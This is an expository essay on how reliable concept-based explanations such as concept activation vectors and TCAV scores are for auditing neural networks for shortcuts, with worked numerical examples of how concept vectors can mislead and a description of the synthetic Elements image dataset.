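# The reliability of concept-based explanations for auditing neural networks

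## What concept-based explanations are and what an audit asks of them

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name. A concept might be stripes for a network that recognises animals, a ruler beside the mole for one that detects skin cancer, or flattery for a language model. The explanation is often a number that relates a concept to one of the network's answers. For example, the number might be the share of zebra photographs, say 80%, in which a slight push towards "striped" inside the network would raise its score for "zebra".

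Auditors use these explanations mainly to search for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reason. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from medicine. Skin-cancer models can rely on pen markings or plasters on the skin, and models of brain disease can rely on a participant's sex or recruitment site. Test accuracy rarely exposes shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same clinics as the training images and contain the same plasters. The auditor therefore has to look inside the model and decide how far to trust the explanation.

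### Why auditors wanted concepts in place of heatmaps

The most common explanation of an image classifier is still a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel according to its influence on the answer. The basic version uses a derivative. If $h_k(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ on image $x$ (the *logit*, before the network turns scores into probabilities), the heatmap value at pixel $(a,b)$ is

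$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}},$$

the rate at which the score changes when that one pixel changes slightly.

A heatmap shows where in an image something mattered to the network, but not what it was. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) gives the example of an ultrasound scan of a fetal brain, where the map highlights the upper right of the border between brain and skull. The network might be responding to the curvature of the skull, the texture of the brain or a scan artefact in that area, and the map would look the same in each case.

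Heatmaps are also hard to use in an audit because each one explains a single picture, while an auditor usually wants to know about a whole class of pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, imagine heatmaps of two cats, one with brighter ears than the other, and ask whether anyone could tell from them how important ears are for "cat". Someone would have to go through the maps by hand, and couldn't use them to test a property of their choice. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people would rather ask whether the "human" concept mattered to an image classifier's output, whether "glass" or "paper" did, and which of them mattered more. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers needs to ask the same kind of question.

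### Layers, activations and probe datasets

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition, usually applies a simple non-linear rule (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is called the layer's *activations*. In image networks, the activations often form a grid with many values at each position, and the auditor unrolls the grid into one long list. A 14 by 14 grid with 1,024 values at each position becomes a list of 200,704 numbers for each photograph.

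Each of these lists gives the coordinates of a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 200,704 numbers fix a point in a space of 200,704 dimensions, where distance and direction work the same way. Every photograph therefore has a position in every layer. A single coordinate may not correspond to anything with a name, so concept methods generally search for a *direction* in the space, such as one along which photographs become more striped.

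The auditor needs a *probe dataset* to locate the concept in the network. It contains positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not and are often random images. The concept doesn't have to be one that the network was trained on, or that anyone had thought of during training. Kim and colleagues point out that users can supply their own examples, and for some concepts they collected only 30 pictures from an image search engine. The auditor then computes scores on a separate *auditing dataset*. Both datasets are distinct from the training data, which an outside auditor may never see.

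### Building a concept activation vector

Kim and colleagues introduced the *concept activation vector* (CAV), which most later work either uses or tries to fix. The procedure for the concept "striped" is as follows.

1. The auditor collects the probe dataset, for example 100 photographs of striped things and 100 random photographs.
2. The auditor runs all 200 through the finished network and records the activations at one chosen layer. The network itself does not change.
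3. The auditor trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Such a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "striped" when the total is above zero. In symbols, it answers "striped" when $v \cdot a + b > 0$, where $a$ is the list of activations, $v$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the groups.
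4. The auditor takes the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scales it to length one. This is the CAV.

The fourth step needs almost no work, since the weights $v$ are already perpendicular to the boundary. Moving along the CAV raises the classifier's total faster than moving the same distance in any other direction.

In this procedure, only the auditor's choice of photographs defines "striped". The classifier learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so if the striped things were mostly photographed outdoors and the random ones indoors, it can separate them by daylight. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Kim and colleagues use this in a variant they call a relative CAV, where the negatives for "striped" are dotted and meshed textures. The resulting vector picks out what distinguishes stripes from other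 patterns, whereas a vector trained with random negatives can pick out patterned surfaces in general.

### From the vector to the TCAV score

A CAV locates a concept in a layer. Kim and colleagues test whether the concept affects the output by checking how a class score changes when the activations move slightly along the vector. They call this method *testing with CAVs*, or TCAV.

Let $g_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for input $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the remainder of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$, and let $v_{c,l}$ be the CAV for concept $c$. The *directional derivative* is

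$$S_{c,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(g_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_{c,l}\big) - h_{l,k}\big(g_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(g_l(x)\big) \cdot v_{c,l}.$$

The fraction in the middle is the change in the class score when a tiny amount $\epsilon$ of the concept is added, divided by $\epsilon$. The right-hand side gives the same number more quickly. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast the class score rises with each activation separately, and the dot product multiplies it with the CAV entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the directional derivative is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −2), the directional derivative is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the same push lowers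 the score.

The *TCAV score* is the share of a class's inputs with a positive derivative:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{c,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of inputs of class $k$ and the vertical bars count its members. With 200 zebra photographs, 160 of them with a positive derivative, the score is 160/200 = 0.8.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 a neutral one and near 0 a mostly negative one. A score of 0.8 is easily misread to mean that stripes supply 80% of the evidence for "zebra", or that the network is 80% sure of its answer. The paper also stresses that the score discards magnitude, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as a derivative of 10. A derivative of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept with no influence can score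 0.

The score also shares a limitation with the heatmap because both rely on a derivative. The derivative describes the response to an infinitesimal change, not what would happen if somebody removed all the stripes. In layers close to the output, the score can fail completely. If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score of any single CAV must be 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) exclude such layers from their analysis in *Explaining Explainability* for this reason.

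### The test against random vectors

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even two random sets, because the classifier will find some boundary between them and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. Every such vector has a TCAV score. An auditor who sees a score of 0.8 for "striped" therefore needs to know what score a CAV from random photographs would get.

To address this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, using the same positive examples but a new batch of random negatives each time. A meaningful concept should produce similar scores across these runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to account for testing more than one hypothesis. They include only the CAVs that pass in their results.

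Nicolson and colleagues use a version that explicitly compares concept vectors with random ones. For each concept they train 30 CAVs, again with the same positives and different random negatives, and they build a second group of CAVs using random images as both positives and negatives. They then compare the two groups' average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, and count a concept as significant when the p-value is below 0.01. The average score of the random vectors, which they call the null, is the baseline. It is usually close to 0.5, but the auditor measures it rather than assuming that value. In the zebra example, a score of 0.8 for "striped" would be much more informative if the random vectors' scores stayed near 0.5 than if they ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

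Passing the test shows that the vector affects the class score differently from a random vector, but it is not evidence that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. A "striped" vector that actually represents daylight would pass if the network's zebra score depended on daylight. It would pass in all 500 runs because every run uses the same outdoor photographs as positive examples.

### Three related tools

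*Linear probes* predate CAVs and, like them, use a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate classifier on each layer's activations without letting it influence the network. They first used these classifiers to predict the network's own classes, and noted that any other set of labels would work. In language models, according to *LPASS* (2025), researchers usually place a probe after each layer to predict a simple property of the text from that layer's activations. Probe users measure the classifier's accuracy, while CAV users take the classifier's direction and test its effect on the output.

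*Concept bottleneck models* build the concepts in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with two parts. The first, $g$, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second, $f$, computes the answer from that list, so the output is $f(g(x))$. In the paper's running example, the model estimates features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing from a knee X-ray, then grades the arthritis from those estimates. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct the entry and see how the grade changes. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this should work because the image can reach the final prediction only through the predicted concepts. The drawback is that somebody must fix the list of concepts before training and, in the original design, label the training examples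 with them.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) need no list. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few features taken from a big learned dictionary. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it turns activations $a$ into coefficients $c$, rebuilds an approximation $\hat{a}$ from them, and trains to minimise

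$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1.$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network stores more features than it has neurons. The features have no names, so Cunningham and colleagues have a language model read passages on which a feature is active and write a description, then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, treat any such description as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

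### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor first wants to know **whether the concept is encoded**, meaning that it can be decoded from the activations. Schnoor and colleagues measure this *decodability* by the accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV, and the accuracy of a linear probe measures it in the same way. High decodability alone does not show that the network uses the concept, because activations carry a great deal of information about an input, much of it irrelevant to the network's answer. For example, a ruler in the picture will leave traces in the early layers of almost any network.

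The more important question is **whether the model relies on the concept**, meaning that its output depends on it. TCAV tries to measure this with derivatives, and other experiments test it by editing the activations directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims about a single feature that people often conflate: that it predicts the sentiment of a text, that it can be used to steer the sentiment of what the model writes, and that the model's own judgement of sentiment depends on it. Each claim needs its own test. A model can also encode a concept without relying on it. *The Objective Decides* (2026), a paper on networks that predict physical systems, describes how a model can carry the correct physical quantity in its activations, where a probe will find it, but use a shortcut to make its prediction. An auditor who used only the probe would approve the model on the basis of a quantity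 it doesn't use.

An auditor may also need to know **whether the model relies on something nobody listed**. CAVs, probes and bottleneck models all start from concepts that a person or a language model has proposed. Rane and colleagues imagine a brain-disease model for which sex, age and income all score highly. The model may still rely on something else, and scores computed one concept at a time don't show how much they leave unexplained. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders should be used to find such unlisted concepts, even where simpler methods do better on concepts chosen in advance. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have identified it as relevant beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar, as rulers were to dermatologists.

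### What the two kinds of error cost

A *false positive* is a finding that the model relies on a concept when it does not. Suppose an auditor wrongly reports that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers. The developers may spend weeks removing rulers from the images and retraining, possibly cutting off the edges of large lesions, or a hospital may reject a sound model. A false positive can also distract from the concept the model does rely on. Rane and colleagues describe a model that relies on sex, but income and body mass index also receive high scores because they correlate with sex in the auditing dataset. A team that corrected for income would be addressing the wrong concept.

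A *false negative* occurs when an audit fails to report a concept the model relies on. For example, the audit might miss the melanoma classifier's reliance on rulers. In a clinic that photographs moles without rulers, the classifier would then give malignant moles low risk scores. In medicine this is usually a worse error than a false positive, and a clean audit report makes people less likely to look for the problem.

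A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but makes weak shortcuts easier to miss. An auditor who tests 30 concepts, none of which the model uses, should expect 1.5 false alarms at a 5% threshold and 0.3 at a 1% threshold. No threshold corrects the mistaken result for income in the example above, because income's correlation with sex is real. A larger sample from the same population would only make that result look more certain.

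The choice of examples also adds randomness, so two runs of the same analysis can disagree. Other errors come from the vector itself, and Nicolson and colleagues studied three of its properties together. *Entanglement* means that a vector labelled with one concept also responds to another, as when a "red" vector responds to triangles. This leads most directly to false positives, since the model's sensitivity to triangles contributes to the score for red. *Spatial dependence* means that a vector represents the concept at a particular location in the input. It can cause false negatives, as when a vector learned from rulers along the bottom edge of an image misses a model's reliance on rulers at the top. *Layer inconsistency* means that vectors for the same concept in different layers affect the model differently, so an auditor's error can depend on the choice of layer.

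## Theory: why a concept vector can point to the wrong thing

A concept vector can point to the wrong thing even when the auditor calculates it correctly. Most of the ways this happens can be shown with only two activations per photograph, so readers can work through them by hand.

### Three formal definitions

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by comparing dot products. The dot product of an image's activations with a vector measures how far the image lies along that vector. Suppose an auditor has a vector for "red", $v_{\text{red}}$, and a probe dataset for "triangle", with activations $A^+$ for the images that contain triangles and $A^-$ for the images that don't. The red vector is *entangled* with "triangle" if

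$$a^+ \cdot v_{\text{red}} > a^- \cdot v_{\text{red}} \quad \text{for all } a^+ \in A^+ \text{ and } a^- \in A^-,$$

so that every image with a triangle lies further along the red vector than every image without one.

The definition of spatial dependence has the same form, but it compares a concept with itself in two places. Let $A_{\text{left}}$ hold the activations of images with stripes on the left, and $A_{\text{right}}$ those of images with stripes on the right. A vector $v$ for "striped" is *spatially dependent* with respect to these locations if

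$$a_{\text{left}} \cdot v > a_{\text{right}} \cdot v \quad \text{for all } a_{\text{left}} \in A_{\text{left}} \text{ and } a_{\text{right}} \in A_{\text{right}}.$$

This requires activations that carry information about location. Nicolson and colleagues define that condition separately. It holds when some function can recover the concept's location from the activations of every image.

Layer consistency involves two layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_{l_1}$ of an earlier layer into the activations $a_{l_2}$ of a later one. The vectors $v_{l_1}$ and $v_{l_2}$ for a concept are *consistent* if, for every input,

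$$f(a_{l_1} + v_{l_1}) = a_{l_2} + v_{l_2}.$$

Adding the concept in the earlier layer and running the network forward must give exactly the same activations as adding it in the later layer.

The conditions are very strict because they have to hold for every example. With 100 triangle images and 100 others, the entanglement condition covers 10,000 pairs, and a single exception means the red vector doesn't formally count as entangled. Most vectors would fail the same condition for their own concept. If every positive example lay further along the vector than every negative one, some threshold would classify all the examples correctly, but the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach only 80–95% accuracy, according to Nicolson and colleagues. Failing the formal test therefore doesn't show that a vector is free of entanglement. A more useful measure is the share of pairs that satisfy the inequality,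 which statisticians call the AUC. It is about 0.5 for a red vector that doesn't respond to triangles and 1 for one that meets the strict condition.

Layer consistency is desirable, but its definition is so strict that almost any pair of vectors counts as inconsistent, including pairs whose mismatch is too small to matter to an auditor.

### A ruler vector that responds to plasters

Suppose a layer of a skin-cancer classifier has two activations, both near 0 when the photograph contains neither a ruler nor a plaster. A ruler adds 1 to the first activation, and a plaster adds 1 to the second. An auditor wants a vector for "ruler", but the clinic that supplied the ruler photographs also uses a lot of plasters, so 90% of the positive examples contain a plaster, compared with 10% of the negative examples.

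The positive examples then average (1, 0.9) and the negative ones (0, 0.1). The simplest way to build a CAV is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives

$$(1,\ 0.9) - (0,\ 0.1) = (1,\ 0.8).$$

Several published methods compute something close to the difference of means. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that two of them, PatternCAV and FastCAV, give the difference of means except for its length. Ridge regression, which trains a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same direction as the penalty grows.

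Now suppose the model's melanoma score rises with the second activation and doesn't depend on the first, which means the model relies on plasters and not on rulers. The score's gradient is (0, *p*) for each photograph, where *p* is some positive number, so the directional derivative along the ruler vector is 0.8*p*. Because this is positive for every photograph, the TCAV score for "ruler" is 1.

The TCAV score also passes the significance test, because the random vectors score 0.5 on average and the ruler vectors score 1 every time. Yet adding a ruler to a photograph, with nothing else changed, would not affect the melanoma score. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a concept's effect as the average change in output under this kind of edit, and reports a trained network in which colour had zero effect but a TCAV score of 1.0.

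A classifier's vector may tilt less towards plasters than the difference of means does. Suppose each activation also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.01. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, here divides the difference of means on each axis by the variance within the groups. On the first axis the only variance is noise, so the weight is 1/0.01 = 100. On the second axis, each group contains some photographs with plasters and some without, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the noise variance. The weight is therefore 0.8/0.10 = 8. The weights (100, 8) point in the same direction as (1, 0.08), so the tilt towards plasters is a tenth of what it was. The derivative falls from 0.8*p* to 0.08*p* but is still positive for every photograph, so the TCAV score is still 1.

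The smaller tilt does help with models that use both concepts, because the ruler part of the vector can then outweigh the plaster part.

| Gradient of the melanoma score | Effect of adding a ruler | Derivative along (1, 0.8) | Derivative along (1, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | none | +0.80 | +0.08 |
| (−0.5, 1) | lowers the score | +0.30 | −0.42 |
| (0.8, −1) | raises the score | 0 | +0.72 |

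The difference of means gets the sign wrong for the model in the second row and misses the third model's reliance on rulers. The classifier is right about both and fails only for the model that doesn't use rulers, where even a tiny tilt decides the sign because nothing offsets it. An auditor looking for false positives should be most worried about this situation. A score that accounted for the size of the derivative, such as the smooth version that Schnoor and colleagues propose in *α-TCAV*, could at least distinguish 0.08 from 0.8.

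The result also depends on the negative examples, which auditors tend to choose with less care. If all the negatives had contained plasters, the difference of means would have been (1, −0.1), and the same model would have received a TCAV score of 0 for "ruler" instead of 1. The 2025 paper on concept activation vectors calls the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and describes an attack that manipulates the vector to push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1.

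Even a balanced probe dataset can produce a vector with more than one meaning. For example, if each image shows a single shape that is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and a layer has one activation for each colour, the red images average (1, 0, 0) and random images average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The red vector is the difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). It means "red, not green and not blue", which is how Nicolson and colleagues describe the red vectors in their networks. A model that only lowers its score for green would therefore seem to respond to red. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know, because repainting a green shape red would raise the score but repainting a blue one red would not.

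### Noise that two activations share

A classifier's weights can tilt away from a concept even when no other concept is more common among the positive examples. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem in recordings of brain activity. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

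$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). But switching the signal on changes only $x_1$, so the signal moves the data in the direction (1, 0). The second channel contains no signal, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the first channel's because it measures the heartbeat, which the classifier has to remove. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the source of the signal could cut in the wrong place.

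The same arithmetic applies to a neural network if $s$ is the presence of a ruler in a photograph and $d$ is the photograph's brightness. Suppose the melanoma score increases with $x_1 + 2x_2$. Adding a ruler raises $x_1$ and therefore the score. But the gradient points along (1, 2), and its dot product with the classifier's weights is 1 − 2 = −1. The derivative is therefore negative for every photograph, the TCAV score is 0, and the auditor wrongly concludes that rulers make the model less likely to report melanoma. If the auditor had used the direction (1, 0), the TCAV score would have been 1.

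Haufe and colleagues give a second example, in which the larger weight goes to a channel that does not distinguish the groups by itself. The two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel, but noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the group labels, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. More data would not remove the weight on the second channel, since these weights are the best for telling the groups apart.

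Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, brought this argument to CAVs and worked out the size of the tilt in two dimensions. In their model the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Each activation has its own noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a further noise source with variance 1 runs along a line at an angle $\alpha$ to the second axis. Among all weight vectors whose first entry is 1, the one with the least noise in its output is

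$$\left(1,\ -\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\alpha}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\alpha}\right).$$

The second entry is zero only if the shared noise runs along one of the axes. At 45 degrees with $\sigma = 0.1$, it is −0.98, which makes the vector close to the weights (1, −1). Pahde and colleagues prove that two common ways of training CAVs, logistic regression and support vector machines, tend to produce the tilted vector instead of the true direction. They also simulated a model that did not respond to the concept. The sensitivity they measured along the classifier's vector changed as they rotated the noise, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero.

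*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general reason for the mismatch, which is that a classifier's weights and the displacement that a concept causes are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Rewriting the activations $a$ as $Ma$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, changes a displacement $v$ to $Mv$. For the classifier to give the same answers as before, its weights $w$ have to become $M^{-\top}w$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $M$.

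Engineers can often rescale a network's activations without changing its output. Suppose a concept displaces the activations along (1, 1), a classifier's weights are also (1, 1), and the gradient for a photograph is (1, −2). The derivative along either vector is −1. Dividing the first activation by 10 and multiplying its outgoing connections by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The gradient becomes (10, −2) and the displacement (0.1, 1), so the derivative along the displacement is still 1 − 2 = −1. But the weights become (10, 1), and the derivative along them rises to 100 − 2 = 98. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights of logistic regression without a penalty change in this way. A TCAV score computed from such weights can therefore change sign between two versions of a network that produce the same output for every input.

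Subtracting means avoids these problems because noise that is the same in both groups cancels out on average. Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based vectors of this kind as a remedy. But in the plaster example, the difference of means had a tilt of 0.8 and the classifier only 0.08. Neither method is better in both situations, and an auditor usually doesn't know which situation a layer is in. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a pattern-based vector points to a mixture of concepts if their labels are correlated. It also explains that auditors usually take all the probe images from one class so that the features that define the class appear about equally often in both groups and drop out of the comparison. For plasters, this would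 work only if they were as common in that class's photographs with rulers as in those without.

### Concepts that always appear together

Suppose that every photograph contains either both a ruler and a plaster or neither. All the photographs then lie near (0, 0) or (1, 1). The ruler may cause the first activation and the plaster the second, or the other way round, or the ruler may cause both. These explanations all predict the same data, so collecting more photographs from the same clinic will never distinguish between them. The model's answers will not help either, because a model that uses only the first activation will agree on every photograph with a model that uses only the second.

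The technical term for this is *non-identifiability*. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough. Here, a single photograph with a ruler and no plaster would separate them if it mapped exactly to (1, 0). A real layer has noise in many thousands of activations, so one photograph is very weak evidence for a concept's direction.

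Concept directions found automatically, without labels, can also point to the wrong thing. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) examines two standard methods for finding them. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, so it can recover the true concepts only if they are uncorrelated and the network stores them at right angles. Independent component analysis doesn't require right angles, but it needs the concepts to be statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Real concepts are often correlated, as jack-o'-lanterns and darkness are in the paper's example.

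Another solution is to create the missing examples. Goyal and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. If somebody edits the cars out and the "bicycle" output barely changes, the classifier does not rely on cars, however strong the correlation. The edit has to change one concept and leave the others alone, which Goyal and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. For example, making a green shape red also removes the green.

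### A concept in the wrong place

Suppose an image network's grid of activations is reduced to two, one that responds to stripes on the left and one to stripes on the right. In the probe dataset, all the positive examples have stripes on the left, and the negative examples have no stripes. The average activations are (1, 0) for the positives and (0, 0) for the negatives, so the "striped" vector is (1, 0).

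If a class's score instead depends only on stripes on the right, its gradient is (0, *p*) for every photograph, again with a positive *p*. The derivative along the striped vector is then zero, so the test does not detect the model's reliance on stripes. In a real layer, the vector's second entry would be a small random number instead of exactly zero, so some CAVs would score 1 and others 0. Their average would be near 0.5, the same as for random vectors, and the auditor would report no significant effect.

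Random negatives can make the result worse. If 10% of them have stripes on the left and 10% on the right, their average is (0.1, 0.1) and the vector becomes (0.9, −0.1). The derivative is now slightly negative for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to count against the class.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest a check for convolutional networks, which store their activations as a grid. The auditor reshapes the CAV to match the grid and computes the length of the part at each position. A layer with a 14 by 14 grid has 196 of these *spatial norms*. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score. In the example, the norms are 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the auditor would see that the vector does not cover the right-hand side. Averaging the entries at each position would be less reliable, because large positive and negative entries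 could cancel in the average and still affect the derivative.

An auditor can fix this by using positive examples of which half have stripes on the left and half on the right. The vector becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the test finds the class that depends on the right. But the test would then miss a class whose score rises with stripes on the right and falls by the same amount with stripes on the left, because the gradient is proportional to (−1, 1) and its dot product with (0.5, 0.5) is zero. Separate vectors for the left and the right would reveal both effects. Spatial dependence can therefore be useful if the auditor introduces it on purpose, and for a concept such as dark corners in a skin photograph, the vector ought to depend on location.

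An auditor might instead prefer a layer that no longer records location. Many image networks have one just before the output, where they average the activations over all positions. But in the convolutional networks that Nicolson and colleagues studied, only a linear step follows this averaging, so any single vector there must have a TCAV score of 0 or 1.

### When vectors in two layers can match

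Let $u$ be a concept vector in an earlier layer and $v$ the vector for the same concept in a later one. They are consistent if $f(a + u) = f(a) + v$ for all activations $a$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the map between the layers has the form

$$f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ is periodic along $u$, which means that $g(a + u) = g(a)$. Their proof differentiates both sides of the consistency condition. Because $v$ is the same for all activations, it disappears, which leaves $f'(a + u) = f'(a)$. The slope of $f$ therefore repeats with every step of $u$. Integrating the average slope gives the linear part $Ma$, and integrating what remains gives $g$.

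There is also a shorter route without calculus. Choose any matrix $M$ for which $Mu = v$, and let $g(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then

$$g(a + u) = f(a) + v - Ma - v = g(a).$$

This version also covers functions with corners, such as the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which many networks use. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and has no derivative at zero.

The function $f(a) = a + \sin(2\pi a)$ has a periodic part. A step of 1 raises it by exactly 1 from any starting point, because the sine returns to the same value. Nicolson and colleagues think a trained network is unlikely to contain a function whose period matches a concept vector. But a constant also counts as periodic, so the theorem is a little less restrictive than it looks. For example, $f(a_1, a_2) = a_1 + a_2^2$ is not linear, but increasing $a_1$ by 1 always adds 1. The map between the layers can be nonlinear in other directions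 as long as it is linear along $u$.

ReLU is nonlinear, so the same change in its input can change its output by different amounts. When a single activation increases by 1, the output rises by 1 if the activation starts at 2, rises by 0.6 if it starts at −0.4, and stays at 0 if it starts at −3. No single $v$ can equal all three changes. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, has the same problem everywhere along its curve. Increasing its input by 1 raises the output by 0.23 from a start of 0, but by only 0.03 from a start of 3.

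The theorem applies to all possible activations, but real photographs produce only a limited range of them. If an activation were above zero for every photograph, both before and after the step, ReLU would leave it unchanged and the vectors could match perfectly. Experiments are needed to measure how close trained networks come to this. Nicolson and colleagues adjusted the later vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible, but some mismatch remained.

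### What one layer can tell an auditor

TCAV works with infinitesimal steps, so it doesn't need vectors that match exactly. For any one photograph, a tiny step in the earlier layer corresponds to some tiny step in the later one. But that corresponding step can differ between photographs, while the later layer has a single CAV for all of them. TCAV therefore tests slightly different things in the two layers, and the results can disagree without either being wrong.

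Suppose an early layer has one activation for the contrast of the stripes, from 0 to 1. The next layer subtracts 0.5 and applies ReLU, so it responds only to bold stripes, and the zebra score rises with the result. The contrast is above 0.5 in 40% of the zebra photographs. In the early layer, slightly more contrast raises the zebra score only for those photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.4. In the later layer, a push towards "bold stripes" raises the score of every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. Both scores are correct, but an auditor who compared the early one with 0.5 would think that stripes count slightly against "zebra". Random vectors in that layer would average 0.2, because photographs with a derivative of zero never count as positive, which is a good reason to measure the baseline in each layer.

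Different layers can also represent different parts of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that lie far along their "car" vectors. The images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars. For a class such as "filing cabinet", boxes might well raise the score and car parts lower it. The results for "car" would then be opposite at the two layers, even though each would be correct for what that layer's vector represents.

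An auditor cannot tell which layer to believe by comparing their concept vectors directly. Yao and colleagues point out that moving a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map, even if both layers have the same number of activations. If a later layer only swapped two activations, the vector (1, 0) would become (0, 1). The two vectors would be consistent, but an auditor who measured the angle between them would get 90 degrees and think they were unrelated.

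A TCAV score from one layer therefore supports a claim only about that layer's version of the concept, and an audit report should name the layer. A null result at that layer does not show that the model ignores the concept, because the output may depend on a version that only another layer's vector captures. If scores from different layers disagree, the layers may represent different versions of the concept, or entanglement may have distorted one of the vectors. Agreement can also mislead, because the auditor trains the vectors for all layers on the same photographs. If most of the ruler photographs contain plasters, the ruler vector can tilt towards plasters in every layer.

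## Experiments on synthetic images with a known answer

An auditor who finds a high TCAV score for rulers usually has no known answer to check it against. Nicolson and colleagues created a dataset with known answers, called Elements, by generating their own images and deciding in advance which concepts define each class.

### What Elements controls

Each Elements image is 256 pixels square and contains four objects. A program chooses each object's colour, shape, texture, brightness, size and position, and shifts the texture slightly so that spots don't always fall in the same place. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spotted and striped). A simpler version has three colours, four shapes and the same textures. An image takes 0.004 seconds to generate, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered 3D scenes, so building a new version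 for every experiment is practical.

Every combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted green squares", is a class, which gives 69 classes in the simpler version. An image belongs to a class if any of its four objects fits the description. The network therefore has to detect which properties belong to the same object. For example, an image whose only striped object is a square doesn't belong to "striped triangles", even if it also contains a spotted triangle.

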